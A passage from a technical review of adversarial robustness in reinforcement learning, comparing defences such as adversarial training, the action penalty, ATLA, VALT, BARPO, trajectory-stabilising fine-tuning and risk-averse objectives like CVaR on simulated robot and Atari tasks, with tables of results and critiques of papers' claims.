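Returns can also differ sharply when trajectories do not diverge. Suppose two walkers stay within a millimetre of each other, and at step 200 one torso is at a height of 0.8005 metres and the other is at 0.7995. The second has dropped below the task's 0.8-metre limit, so its episode ends with about 900 points, while the first may go on to collect 4,500. The Lyapunov exponent could be negative throughout. An attack that pushes only some episodes across such a threshold produces the two-outcome pattern described earlier.

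*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that early termination adds discontinuities to the return, using the example of a humanoid that must walk for 1,000 steps. These discontinuities cause problems for training methods that differentiate through the simulator. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes they don't occur.

Rahn and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. For each task, they took ten failure-prone TD3 policies and compared a successful run with a failed run from each. In almost every pair, the two runs collected reward at nearly the same rate until the robot in the failed run made a sudden misstep. On Walker2D, the misstep ended the episode. They conclude that the low returns come from sudden collapses, and that the failing policies are otherwise about as good as the successful ones.

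Sudden failure doesn't rule out exponential growth, though. At a growth rate of 0.161 per step, a difference of 0.0001 is still below 0.04 after 37 steps, but reaches about 1 only 20 steps later. The rewards would look identical for most of that time and then split abruptly. Rahn and colleagues compared rewards and gaits, but they would have needed to measure the distance between the states before each misstep to tell the two explanations apart.

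Returns also spread in tasks that never end early, so early termination can't be the whole explanation. In Young and Pugeault's experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah episodes also run to full length, yet random noise made the standard PPO policy's returns far more variable, as described earlier. In Rahn and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, failing runners got stuck in positions that earned little reward, and only some of them recovered.

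Falling is harder to rule out as an explanation than termination. A robot stuck on its back loses reward whether or not the episode ends, so any small difference that decides whether it falls will produce a large difference in return. Falling is also compatible with error growth, since a tiny error can grow until it upsets the robot's balance, and the fall then turns a moderate difference in posture into a large loss of reward. This combination seems the most likely explanation for the erratic walkers, but no experiment described here has measured how much each part contributes.

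One way to separate the effect of the termination threshold from that of exponential divergence would be to run an attacked policy from pairs of almost identical starting states, with early termination switched on and then off. If the states stay close until one robot crosses the threshold, and the returns stay close when termination is off, the threshold is responsible for the difference in returns. If the states move apart exponentially well before any fall, divergence contributes to it.

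### Diverging paths with steady returns

Trajectories can also separate without making the return unpredictable, because the effect on the return depends on whether the states they reach earn different rewards. On Pointmass, Dreamer V3 had a positive exponent for states but a negative one for rewards. The point kept moving unpredictably, but within a region where rewards were high. The state exponent on Cheetah Run was almost the same (0.0337, compared with 0.0326 on Pointmass), but the reward exponent there was positive. Walker Stand had the highest exponent of the seven tasks, yet its average reward was 973 out of 1,000.

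Feedback can also prevent divergence. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares policies, which respond to the current state, with sequences of torques planned in advance. As episodes lengthened from 1 to 20 seconds, the return became a more irregular function of the planned torques, but it was a much more regular function of a policy's weights. This fits the negative exponents of SAC and TD3 on the simplest tasks, where the best behaviour is to return to one position and stay there.

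Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that the distribution of returns may be stable even where single trajectories are unpredictable. They compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which returns must shift to turn one distribution into the other. If a small change in the state causes a similarly small change in the distribution of the next state, the distribution of returns also changes smoothly. An operator might then be able to predict the average and spread of returns, though not the result of the next episode.

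At γ = 0.99, the condition requires two nearby states to lead to distributions of next states that are at most about 1% further apart than the states themselves. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fully observed chaotic system without randomness can't meet this condition, and they expect noise to help. But simple additive noise doesn't help in a single step, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their averages, and adding the same noise to both next states leaves that difference unchanged. Noise would have to act through the system's nonlinear dynamics, for example by varying the action, to bring the averages closer together.

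The experiments concern learning rather than attacks. They compare an ordinary DQN with a version that learns the whole distribution of returns, using six seeds on each of four chaotic systems: two simple mathematical maps and two simulated fluid flows. The distributional version had little or no advantage on the maps and a clearer one on the flows. PPO learned about five times faster than either version and matched or exceeded their best returns on every system except one of the maps.

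One of these maps, the logistic map, also suggests why a strong attack can make returns more consistent in a chaotic system. Its next state is m·x·(1 − x), where x is the current state, and with m = 3.8 the state jumps around unpredictably. The agent can change m by at most 0.1 at each step, but it can still learn to hold the state near a point that the system would otherwise leave. Similarly, an attacker who reacts to the true state at every step might use small pushes to steer every episode to the same failure. Random noise of the same size would send episodes in different directions and spread out their returns.

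## Training policies to act the same under small changes

If training makes a policy choose nearly the same action under any perturbation within the budget, an attack introduces fewer errors into the episode for the dynamics to amplify.

### Training on attacked observations

The oldest method of this kind comes from image classification, where developers attack the network during training so that it learns to classify altered images correctly. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested this on PPO. They ran a critic attack during half or all of the training steps and otherwise trained as usual.

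An ordinary Hopper policy scored 3,168 ± 542 without an attack. The policy attacked on half of its training steps scored 174 ± 146, and the one attacked on every step scored 6.1 ± 2.6. Neither had learned to hop. Walker policies trained in the same two ways scored −11 ± 0.9 and −113 ± 4. These policies had some of the lowest standard deviations in the comparison because they failed in every episode.

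*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* offers a likely explanation. If the perturbations are too strong, a learner may never succeed at the task, and then it gets no feedback on how to improve. The choice of attack was probably also a problem, because the critic attack is weak against PPO and so prepares a policy poorly for stronger attacks.

Training a policy under attack doesn't always protect it. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a Hopper policy that had been trained against the critic attack. It scored 2,755 ± 582 without an attack, but the strongest attack cut its return to 291 ± 7, less than the 636 ± 9 of an ordinary policy. Similarly, in the Atari game Pong, a DQN attacked on half of its training frames averaged 10.1 ± 6.6 without an attack but lost every attacked game 21–0.

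### Penalising the largest change of action

The state-adversarial regulariser, called the action penalty below, leaves the training observations unaltered and changes the training objective instead. For PPO it works as follows:

1. Run the current policy normally and collect a batch of states.
2. For each state s, search the perturbation budget for the false observation ŝ that changes the policy's average torques the most.
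3. Calculate the penalty for that change.
4. Add up the penalties, multiply them by a weight κ, and update the policy to raise the return while lowering this total.

The penalty for one state is

½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ is the vector of average torques and Σ contains the variances of the policy's random choices around them. For a single joint, suppose that the average torque moves from 0.2 to 0.5 and the policy's standard deviation is 0.3. The torque has moved by one standard deviation, so the penalty is ½ × 1² = 0.5. A change twice as large would cost four times as much. Lowering this penalty also lowers a limit on the total variation distance, the quantity that bounds the lost value in the 2020 theorem.

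Step 2 is the hard part because the penalty has zero gradient at ŝ = s, so a gradient search that starts from the true observation never moves. Zhang and colleagues used two solutions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each step of the search, but it may miss the worst observation. Convex relaxation calculates an upper limit on the penalty for any observation within the budget. This limit may be higher than necessary, but the true maximum can't exceed it, so lowering the limit during training also constrains the true maximum.

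A DQN needs a different penalty because its action either changes or doesn't. Let a\* be the move it prefers at the true observation. The penalty is

max{ largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*), −c }

where the search covers every permitted ŝ and every other move a. Suppose that at the worst ŝ another move scores 9.6 and a\* scores 9.2. The penalty is then 0.4, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. With c = 0.5, the pressure stops once a\* leads by at least 0.5 throughout the budget. This pushes decision boundaries away from the observations in the batch. It also treats a\* as correct even if it is a poor move, so the penalty can make a mistake more consistent.

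The table shows returns under the strongest of five attacks on PPO policies. Humanoid is a walking figure whose observation has 376 numbers.

| Task | No penalty | Penalty, SGLD | Penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 734 ± 45 | 1,403 ± 55 | 1,224 ± 48 |
| Walker | 914 ± 54 | 2,468 ± 1,205 | 2,076 ± 667 |
| Humanoid | 884 ± 356 | 6,074 ± 1,108 | 4,690 ± 1,245 |

The penalty raised every average reward. It barely changed the standard deviation on Hopper but at least tripled it on the other two tasks. Both the average and the standard deviation also rose for a DQN playing BankHeist under PGD attack, from 56 ± 21 to 1,006 ± 226. On Pong, the agent lost every game without the penalty and won every game with it, and the standard deviation was zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 PPO policies per method on each task. The penalty improved the median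 and both quartiles of the rewards under attack, so the gains don't depend on one lucky seed.

A policy can reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring its observations, so the penalty's weight κ can't be too large. With κ = 1, the highest value that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021, a Hopper policy earned a reward of only 1,436 ± 96 without an attack.

### Alternating training with a learned adversary

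The action penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes of action from harmless ones. It also can't fix a policy that chooses a risky route, such as the one past the traps in the grid maze. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses both problems by training the policy and an attacker in turn:

1. Freeze the attacker, let the policy act on its false observations for a batch of episodes, and update the policy with PPO.
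2. Freeze the policy, run another batch, and update the attacker with PPO to lower the policy's return.
3. Repeat.

With the attacker frozen, the policy faces a task in which no single observation reveals the true state, but earlier observations can help it work out that state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested policies with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from step to step. The table gives their results on HalfCheetah. Each row is the median policy of 21, and the last column gives results under the strongest of six attacks.

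| Training method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 ± 98 | −660 ± 219 |
| PPO with memory | 5,609 ± 98 | −886 ± 30 |
| Critic attack during training | 5,241 ± 1,162 | 447 ± 192 |
| Action penalty | 3,632 ± 20 | 3,028 ± 23 |
| ATLA | 5,417 ± 49 | 2,170 ± 2,097 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 ± 109 | 2,485 ± 1,488 |
| ATLA with memory and action penalty | 6,157 ± 852 | 4,806 ± 603 |

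Memory alone gave no protection. ATLA without memory raised the average reward under attack by about 2,800 points, but the standard deviation was almost as large as the new average. Adding memory to ATLA raised the average here by another 315 points, but the standard error of that gain is about 360, so the improvement is not clear. The gains from adding memory were clear on the walker and Ant.

The choice between the combined policy in the last row and the action penalty alone is less obvious than it looks from the averages. The penalty alone halved the clean return, but the resulting policy lost little under attack and behaved almost identically in every episode. The combined policy was less steady, but even one standard deviation below its average it earned about 4,200 points, well above the penalty policy's 3,028.

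That advantage may not hold against better attackers. Under PA-AD, a HalfCheetah policy trained against a learned attacker averaged about 2,600 points, only slightly more than the lowest average for the policy trained with just the action penalty.

The combined method also had the highest average return under attack on the other three tasks, but its effect on the spread was mixed. On Ant, it reached 3,765 ± 101, compared with −872 ± 436 for ordinary PPO, so it raised the average and reduced the spread. On Hopper, the average return also rose, from 636 ± 9 to 1,772 ± 802, but the spread increased.

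### VALT: an adversary without its own training

Alternating training takes about twice as many simulated steps because the attacker needs its own episodes. It is also hard to combine with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which save time by reusing experience from earlier versions of the policy. The attacker has to learn against the current policy, and the stored experience doesn't show how that policy would respond.

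*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* proposes virtual alternative training (VALT), which avoids this problem. The attacker's expected reward is the negative of the policy's, so the policy's own Q-function can also rate false observations for the attacker. VALT uses it to define a "soft" adversary that favours harmful observations without always choosing the worst:

probability of ŝ ∝ p(ŝ) · exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α)

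Here p is uniform noise within the budget, and V(s, ŝ) is the expected return when the true state is s but the policy responds to ŝ. (The full version includes SAC's bonus for varied actions.) The number α controls how selective the adversary is. With α = 10, it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an observation with an expected return of 90 as one with an expected return of 100. A very small α gives the worst case, and a very large one gives random noise.

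One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with the worst observation that a gradient search can find. The table compares both with SAC under the strongest of eight attacks, which include adversaries trained with PPO and with SAC. Each result comes from 20 episodes of the median policy.

| Task | SAC | SAC with action penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
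|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 ± 267 | 2,026 ± 417 | 4,647 ± 180 | 3,584 ± 61 |
| Hopper | 2,979 ± 1 | 2,947 ± 6 | 3,212 ± 4 | 2,986 ± 3 |
| Walker | 337 ± 567 | 5,180 ± 808 | 3,442 ± 2,428 | 4,981 ± 1,567 |
| Ant | −1,953 ± 1,213 | 68 ± 1,016 | 1,487 ± 1,176 | 2,757 ± 1,297 |

VALT's best result is on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS had more than double the action penalty's average return under attack, with a smaller spread. VALT-EPS needed one million simulated steps, while ATLA with the action penalty needed ten million and reached 3,504 ± 720 under the same attacks. However, VALT-EPS had a lower return without attacks than ordinary SAC, at 6,027 compared with 10,985.

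The paper's claim that both versions outperform SAC with the action penalty doesn't hold on the walker. VALT-EPS averaged 1,738 points less than SAC, about three times the standard error of the difference, and its standard deviation was three times as large. VALT-SOFT averaged 199 points less, which could easily be chance. The walker is the only task on which the VALT policies were trained without the action penalty, which may explain the result. On Ant, PPO with the action penalty scored 3,196 ± 83, beating both versions, though it took more than three times as many steps.

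### Weaker adversaries during training

VALT's adversary is deliberately weaker than the worst case. This may help because a policy trained against the strongest available adversary can fail to learn its task well. In the experiments in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), an ordinary HalfCheetah policy earned 5,048 points without an attack and −213 ± 103 under the strongest of six attacks. A policy trained against the strongest available adversary was steadier, earning 1,079 ± 48 under the worst attack, but it earned only 1,412 without one.

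The paper argues that this sacrifice isn't necessary in principle. If no permitted perturbation changes which action is best, the same policy is optimal with and without an attack. That policy is hard to find, however. Training algorithms improve a policy through small steps that each raise the return. A strong adversary sharply lowers the return of every vulnerable policy, so training may have to go through much worse policies to reach a good robust one, and it gets stuck. In a toy task with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

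The assumption that small changes leave the best action the same is a strong one. It fails in the grid maze, for example, where neighbouring squares require different moves. The paper's explanation is more plausible for tasks where a slight sensor error wouldn't change the best action.

The proposed method, BARPO, trains the policy to earn a high return against an adversary that looks for the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. The MAD attack has the same goal, and pursuing it is usually less damaging than directly minimising the return. BARPO combines this adversarial training with ordinary training on unaltered observations. The table shows the median of 17 policies per method under the strongest of six attacks.

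| Task | PPO | PPO with action penalty | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 ± 2 | 1,286 ± 282 | 1,340 ± 42 |
| Walker | 336 ± 252 | 997 ± 1,152 | 2,699 ± 1,192 |
| HalfCheetah | −213 ± 103 | 1,443 ± 1,082 | 3,181 ± 1,593 |
| Ant | −3,107 ± 1,071 | 2,355 ± 1,620 | 2,825 ± 757 |

BARPO kept most of the clean return, scoring 4,837 on HalfCheetah. Its average returns under attack are the highest in the table, although its lead over the action penalty on Hopper is only 54 points, with a standard error of about 40. Its spread was larger than ordinary PPO's on every task except Ant.

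Even on Ant, an operator who cares most about avoiding bad episodes might prefer RADIAL to BARPO, despite RADIAL's lower average return. RADIAL, which trains with calculated bounds on the network's outputs, averaged 2,364 ± 47 there. If the returns were roughly bell-shaped, the worst 5% of episodes would average about 2,270 with RADIAL and 1,260 with BARPO.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. A robot in an open area may have time to recover from a badly corrupted observation, while the same corruption on a narrow bridge could make crossing impossible. The method therefore limits the attack so that a policy adapted to it could still achieve

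worst-case value + α · (clean value − worst-case value)

If a state is worth 100 points without an attack and 20 under the worst permitted attack, α = 0.3 requires at least 44 points to remain achievable. In the neural-network version, a critic estimates the expected return for different perturbation sizes and uses these estimates to set the size at each step.

The value of α also affects when the policy should take a safer route, which is roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss under normal conditions. Suppose that avoiding the bridge lowers the reward by 10 points under normal conditions but raises it by 5 in the worst case. With α = 0.3, the threshold is about 4.3 points, so the robot should avoid the bridge. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 10 points, so it should take the bridge.

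In a small grid world with attacks on the agent's movement, planning for the full worst case made the agent so cautious that it never went to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it did. For neural-network policies, the paper reports that intermediate values of α preserve clean performance and give better robustness across perturbation sizes than training with a fixed or randomly drawn size. This is a promising way to avoid the collapse of naive adversarial training. But returns could still be erratic at any one perturbation size, so the reported result alone doesn't establish that the policies are steadier.

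### Where the sensitivity goes

All these methods train policies to resist one kind of change, usually a small change to each input. Korkmaz argues that the methods may leave policies just as sensitive to other changes, or more so.

In 2021, Korkmaz compared ordinary double DQN policies with ones trained using the action penalty on RoadRunner, BankHeist, Freeway and Pong. The Carlini-Wagner attack could still change the penalised policies' preferred action without altering any pixel by more than 1/255, the limit used in training.

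Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much value the policy lost by its own estimate. Her figures correspond to sensitivity as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 2,480 of the 7,056 pixels for the ordinary Pong policy and only four for the penalised one. On BankHeist, the equivalent numbers are about 1,475 and 24. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was sensitive to part of the screen that the player can't reach, and the penalised policy was sensitive to a single column elsewhere. She concludes that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates new ones.

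The maps are good evidence that the sensitivity moves, but not that it grows, because the summary measures only how concentrated it is. Setting a pixel to zero can also be a far larger change than the penalty covers. A second map, based on changes in action probabilities, showed almost no difference in concentration between the two kinds of policy.

In 2023, Korkmaz made the stronger claim that adversarially trained policies are less robust than ordinary ones to natural changes in the image. She tested ordinary double DQN policies, policies with the action penalty, and RADIAL policies, using ten runs per result. The changes were brightness and contrast adjustments, compression artefacts, perspective changes, blur, rotation and small shifts.

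Her direct comparison on BankHeist and Pong doesn't support the claim. Nearly every change ruined the performance of all three kinds of policy, with an impact close to 1. The policies with the action penalty did better than the ordinary ones in five of the 12 cases, worse in four and equally well in three. Most of the differences were tiny. The largest came from blurring BankHeist, which had an impact of 0.003 on the policy with the penalty, 0.983 on the ordinary one and 0.985 on the RADIAL one.

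However, Korkmaz had chosen the strength of these changes to damage ordinary policies, so the adversarially trained ones could not do much worse. She therefore also varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over a wide range, the adversarially trained policies failed while the ordinary ones were almost unaffected. For example, raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 caused near-total failure only in the adversarially trained policies. This is much better evidence for her claim, though it covers only certain changes to Atari images.

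The brightness values appear to be on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If so, even an increase of 3.1 is three times the budget of the action penalty, so the result doesn't contradict the protection measured within that budget. But it matters to anyone who expects a defence against tiny perturbations to help with ordinary variations in lighting or camera angle. The VALT and BARPO results don't resolve this criticism, because those tests used MuJoCo observations that are lists of numbers rather than images.

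### Why a better average can come with more variance

The inverted pendulum, a task in which the policy balances a pole for up to 1,000 points, is the clearest example of how a defence can increase the variance. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG policies on it with and without the action penalty. All of them scored 1,000 ± 0 without an attack. Under the strongest attack, their returns were:

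| Training method | Attacked return |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92 ± 1 |
| Penalty, SGLD | 423 ± 281 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 1,000 ± 0 |

The unprotected policy always failed, and the one trained with convex relaxation always succeeded. The SGLD policy did better than the unprotected one, but it was the only one of the three with unpredictable returns.

Korkmaz's blurred Pong games show the same effect. The ordinary policy had an impact of 1.0 with no spread, and the policy with the action penalty had an impact of 0.805 with a standard deviation of about 0.39. Its ten runs would give nearly this mean and standard deviation if eight failed completely and two were unharmed.

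In the two-outcome model, if an undefended policy fails in 98% of episodes, any defence that lowers the failure rate to between 2% and 98% will increase the standard deviation. The increase is therefore no reason to reject a defence, but it means that some episodes still fail.

A higher average may also leave the worst episodes no better. BARPO raised the average return under attack on HalfCheetah from −213 to 3,181. If every episode earned either the clean average of 4,837 or −213, about a third would still earn −213. The measured spread is smaller than this would produce, so some episodes probably lost only part of their return. But as long as more than 5% of episodes still earn −213, the average of the worst 5% is the same as without the defence.

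## Training for stable trajectories and fewer bad episodes

Even a policy trained to act steadily makes some errors under attack, and the task can amplify them until the robot falls. Ordinary training also maximises the average return, which can be high even if a few episodes go very badly. Some methods address these problems directly by keeping trajectories close together or giving bad episodes more weight.

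### Penalising the spread of imagined trajectories

Young and Pugeault tried to lower the Lyapunov exponents they had measured, so that nearly identical trajectories would separate more slowly. They modified Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on futures predicted by a learned model of the task. The model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. Their version adds three steps:

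1. Generate three imagined trajectories of 15 steps from the same state.
2. At each step, calculate the variance across the three predicted states, and across the three internal representations from which the model predicts further ahead.
3. Add up these variances and include the total as a penalty when updating the policy.

With S_t for the predicted states at step t and H_t for the internal representations, the penalty is

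Var(S₁) + Var(H₁) + … + Var(S₁₅) + Var(H₁₅)

The policy therefore does best by choosing actions that earn a high reward and keep the three futures close together. The table shows averages over three training seeds, without and with the penalty. The step counts are based on growth continuing at the measured rate.

| Task | Exponent per step | Steps for an error of 0.0001 to reach 1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
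| Pointmass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never | 870 → 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 | 979 → 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 | 973 → 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 | 949 → 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 | 646 → 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 | 738 → 675 |

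The penalty worked well on Walker Stand, but on Walker Walk it delayed the growth of the error by only nine steps in an episode of 1,000. The exponent rose on Cartpole Swingup, and reward fell by 8% on Cheetah Run. Only Pointmass had a negative exponent after training.

The short horizon may explain the weak effect on walking. At Walker Walk's original rate, a difference grows only 11-fold in 15 steps, so most of the divergence happens after the imagined trajectories end. The spread also includes the model's own uncertainty, and Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the method may work less well where the model predicts the task poorly.

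Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The penalty improved returns on Walker Walk, Walker Run and both cartpole tasks, but made little difference on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. Changes in the exponent predicted these gains poorly. The exponent fell most on Walker Stand, where returns barely changed, and rose on Cartpole Swingup, where they improved. On Walker Stand, the penalty kept the noisy trajectories closer together, so the robot moved more consistently without earning more reward. They also describe the policies as more resilient to adversarial attacks, but tested them only with random noise.

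### Fine-tuning towards one good run

A reward function often leaves part of the movement unspecified. The reward for Humanoid Walk, for example, depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the limbs can move differently from run to run at no cost. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, specify the rest of the movement by fine-tuning a trained policy to follow one of its own successful runs:

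1. Train a policy on the ordinary reward.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting positions, and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference.
3. Continue training with a new reward for staying close to the reference.

At each step of the fine-tuning, the algorithm finds the reference observation nearest to the current one and takes its successor as the target. If d is the distance between the next observation and this target, the reward is

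1 / (1 + (17/3)d²)

This is 1 when the policy reaches the target exactly, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.42, and 0.15 at a distance of 1. This stage does not use the original task reward.

The experiments covered three walker tasks and three humanoid tasks, with three seeds for each algorithm. The table gives the average exponents before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 → 0.0036 | 0.0084 → 0.0065 |
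| Walker Walk | 0.0661 → 0.0047 | 0.0455 → 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 → 0.0106 | 0.1068 → 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 → 0.0057 | 0.0116 → 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 → 0.0034 | 0.0117 → 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 → 0.0040 | 0.0096 → 0.0064 |

SAC's exponents fell by a factor of 8 to 56. PPO's fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and rose on Walker Walk. Young and Pugeault's claim of a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms is therefore true only of SAC.

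For the SAC policy on Humanoid Walk, an error of 0.0001 would have grown to size 1 in 48 steps before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it would take about 2,700 steps, far longer than an episode. The average reward rose from 920 to 940, partly because the robot fell less often. On five of the six tasks, the SAC exponent dropped below 0.01, where discounting with γ = 0.99 outweighs the growth of errors.

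The exponent needs to be read alongside the reward, because it can fall while the policy gets worse. On Humanoid Stand, PPO scored 84 of 1,000 possible points before fine-tuning and 13 afterwards, while its exponent fell to 0.0036. The reference was the best of 128 poor runs, so fine-tuning probably made the robot fail more consistently.

The GIFT experiments tested stability with tiny changes to the starting state. They included neither observation noise nor deliberate attacks.

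### Stable control with false observations

A policy keeps trajectories together by correcting deviations, but an attacker can falsify the observations that the policy uses to make those corrections. Suppose that a deviation x grows by 20% per step without correction, and the policy subtracts k times the deviation it observes. If the attacker shifts the observation by δ, then

next x = 1.2x − k(x + δ) = (1.2 − k)x − kδ

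Without an attack, a gentle policy with k = 0.4 and an abrupt one with k = 2 both shrink the deviation by 20% per step, although the abrupt one also reverses the deviation's sign each time. Both have the same Lyapunov exponent, ln(0.8), or about −0.22. But an attacker with a budget of ε can push x to almost 2ε under the gentle policy, and to almost 10ε under the abrupt one by reversing the sign of δ at every step.

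Some correction is better than none, because the deviation would otherwise grow indefinitely. But policies with the same exponent can respond very differently to false observations, so an experiment on GIFT would need to attack the policies before and after fine-tuning, using the same budget and a newly trained adversary for each.

### Penalising the variance of returns

Other methods leave the trajectories alone and change how training values the returns. The simplest subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return:

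J = E[G] − β · Var(G), with β > 0

Penalizing variance during training is well established. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) studies the trade-off between mean and variance, and *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) reports significantly lower variance than its baselines at a comparable mean return. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) uses the same objective and subtracts an estimate of the spread from each action's Q-value.

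The objective has a serious flaw when failure is predictable. Consider a walker that scores 4,500 points in 95% of episodes and 900 in the rest, and another that falls early every time:

| Walker | Mean | Variance | J with β = 0.01 | CVaR₁₀% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 in 95% of episodes, 900 in 5% | 4,320 | 615,600 | −1,836 | 2,700 |
| 900 in every episode | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

With β = 0.01, the variance penalty ranks the walker that always falls above the one that usually succeeds. With β = 0.001, the successful walker scores 3,704 and ranks first. In the two-outcome model, where a good episode returns H, a failed one returns L and the failure rate is p, certain failure scores higher whenever

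β · p · (H − L) > 1

The limit for this walker is β = 0.0056, but it depends on the size of the rewards, so a value that works on one task may fail badly on another.

The problem is worse for a policy that trains under attack, because it may fail most of the time at first. When more than half of episodes fail, further failures lower the variance. In this example, with β = 0.01, any further increase in the failure rate above about 51% raises J, so training would push the policy towards failing every time.

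*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine ways to penalise spread in returns, using PPO and an older policy-gradient algorithm. Penalties based on variance, which squares the differences between returns, made training unstable. The Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent episodes, worked more consistently.

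In the two-outcome model, the Gini deviation is p(1 − p)(H − L), which is 171 points for the usually successful walker. Like the variance, it peaks at a failure rate of one half, but it has the same unit as the return. If its weight is at most 1, certain failure can't score higher than occasional failure.

### Training on the worst episodes

Training can also maximise CVaR, the average return of the worst given share of episodes. If q is that share, an equivalent formula makes it easier to optimise:

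CVaR_q(G) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − G, 0)] / q }

For the usually successful walker with q = 10%, the best η is 4,500. The average shortfall below that value is 5% of 3,600, or 180 points, and dividing by q gives 1,800. CVaR is therefore 4,500 − 1,800 = 2,700, as in the table.

CVaR can't fall when returns improve, so it never ranks certain failure above occasional failure. But it can rank them equally. If the walker falls in 10% of episodes or more, its CVaR₁₀% is 900, the same as if it always fell. A policy that fails under most attacks would then gain nothing from failing somewhat less often. A mixed objective avoids this:

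(1 − w) · E[G] + w · CVaR_q(G), with w between 0 and 1

Every reduction in the failure rate raises the mean return, while CVaR gives extra weight to the worst episodes. Luo and colleagues included an equivalent penalty, the difference between the mean and CVaR, and found it as consistent as the Gini deviation.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, instead maximise the expected return while requiring CVaR to stay above a floor. Their method, CPPO, modifies PPO. It runs a batch of episodes and adjusts η to separate the worst ones from the rest. It then updates the policy as if each episode below η had earned

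G − (λ/q)(η − G)

The multiplier λ rises while CVaR is below the floor. With q = λ = 0.1 and η = 4,500, an episode that earned 900 points before a fall counts as −2,700, so avoiding the fall matters much more. The method also raises the floor as the policy improves, using the average return of the worst episodes in the previous batch.

### Risk-averse policies under disturbed observations

Ying and colleagues justify CPPO with a limit on the damage from false observations. As in the 2020 theorem, D is the largest total variation distance that the disturbance can cause, and R is the size of the largest reward. W is the difference in value between the best and worst states:

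largest loss of expected return ≤ D · (γW + 2R) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and W = 50, the right-hand side is 5,150 × D, compared with 19,802 × D in the 2020 theorem. The smaller bound still reaches 200, the largest loss possible with these rewards, when D is about 0.04.

The link to CVaR is also loose, because W covers every state while CPPO constrains only returns from the starting states. A walker always starts upright, so good returns from there are weak evidence of how well it will do after an attacker makes it stumble. Unlike the action penalty, CPPO also does not directly reduce D.

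Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per task with each method. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, CPPO averaged 183 ± 46 points without a disturbance and PPO averaged 122 ± 8, where ± is the standard deviation between seeds. On Hopper, CPPO averaged 3,145 ± 158 and PPO 2,726 ± 886. CPPO also did better on both tasks when Gaussian noise was added to the observations, but its average was already higher without noise, which may account for part of the lead.

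Two other methods lost little reward under noise, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the methods' low values in every state. On Ant, these methods averaged 13 and 7 points even without noise, compared with 3,372 for PPO.

Ying and colleagues also report that CPPO withstood adversarial attacks on observations better than the other methods. None of those methods trains a policy to resist attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether CPPO is better than the action penalty or a learned adversary.

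Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, provide more recent evidence. Their risk-averse objective is an exponential utility:

−(1/k) · log E[exp(−kG)] ≈ E[G] − (k/2) · Var(G) for small k > 0

It resembles the variance penalty when k is small, but the exact expression can't fall when returns improve, so it doesn't favour a policy that is certain to fail. Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of k and calculated a certificate for each policy, which is a proven lower bound on its performance within a perturbation budget.

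On Lunar Lander, where the policy must land a simulated spacecraft, moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially at large budgets. The bounds rose as k went from 0.3 to 0.7 and fell at 0.8. The pattern was similar on CartPole and a machine-maintenance task.

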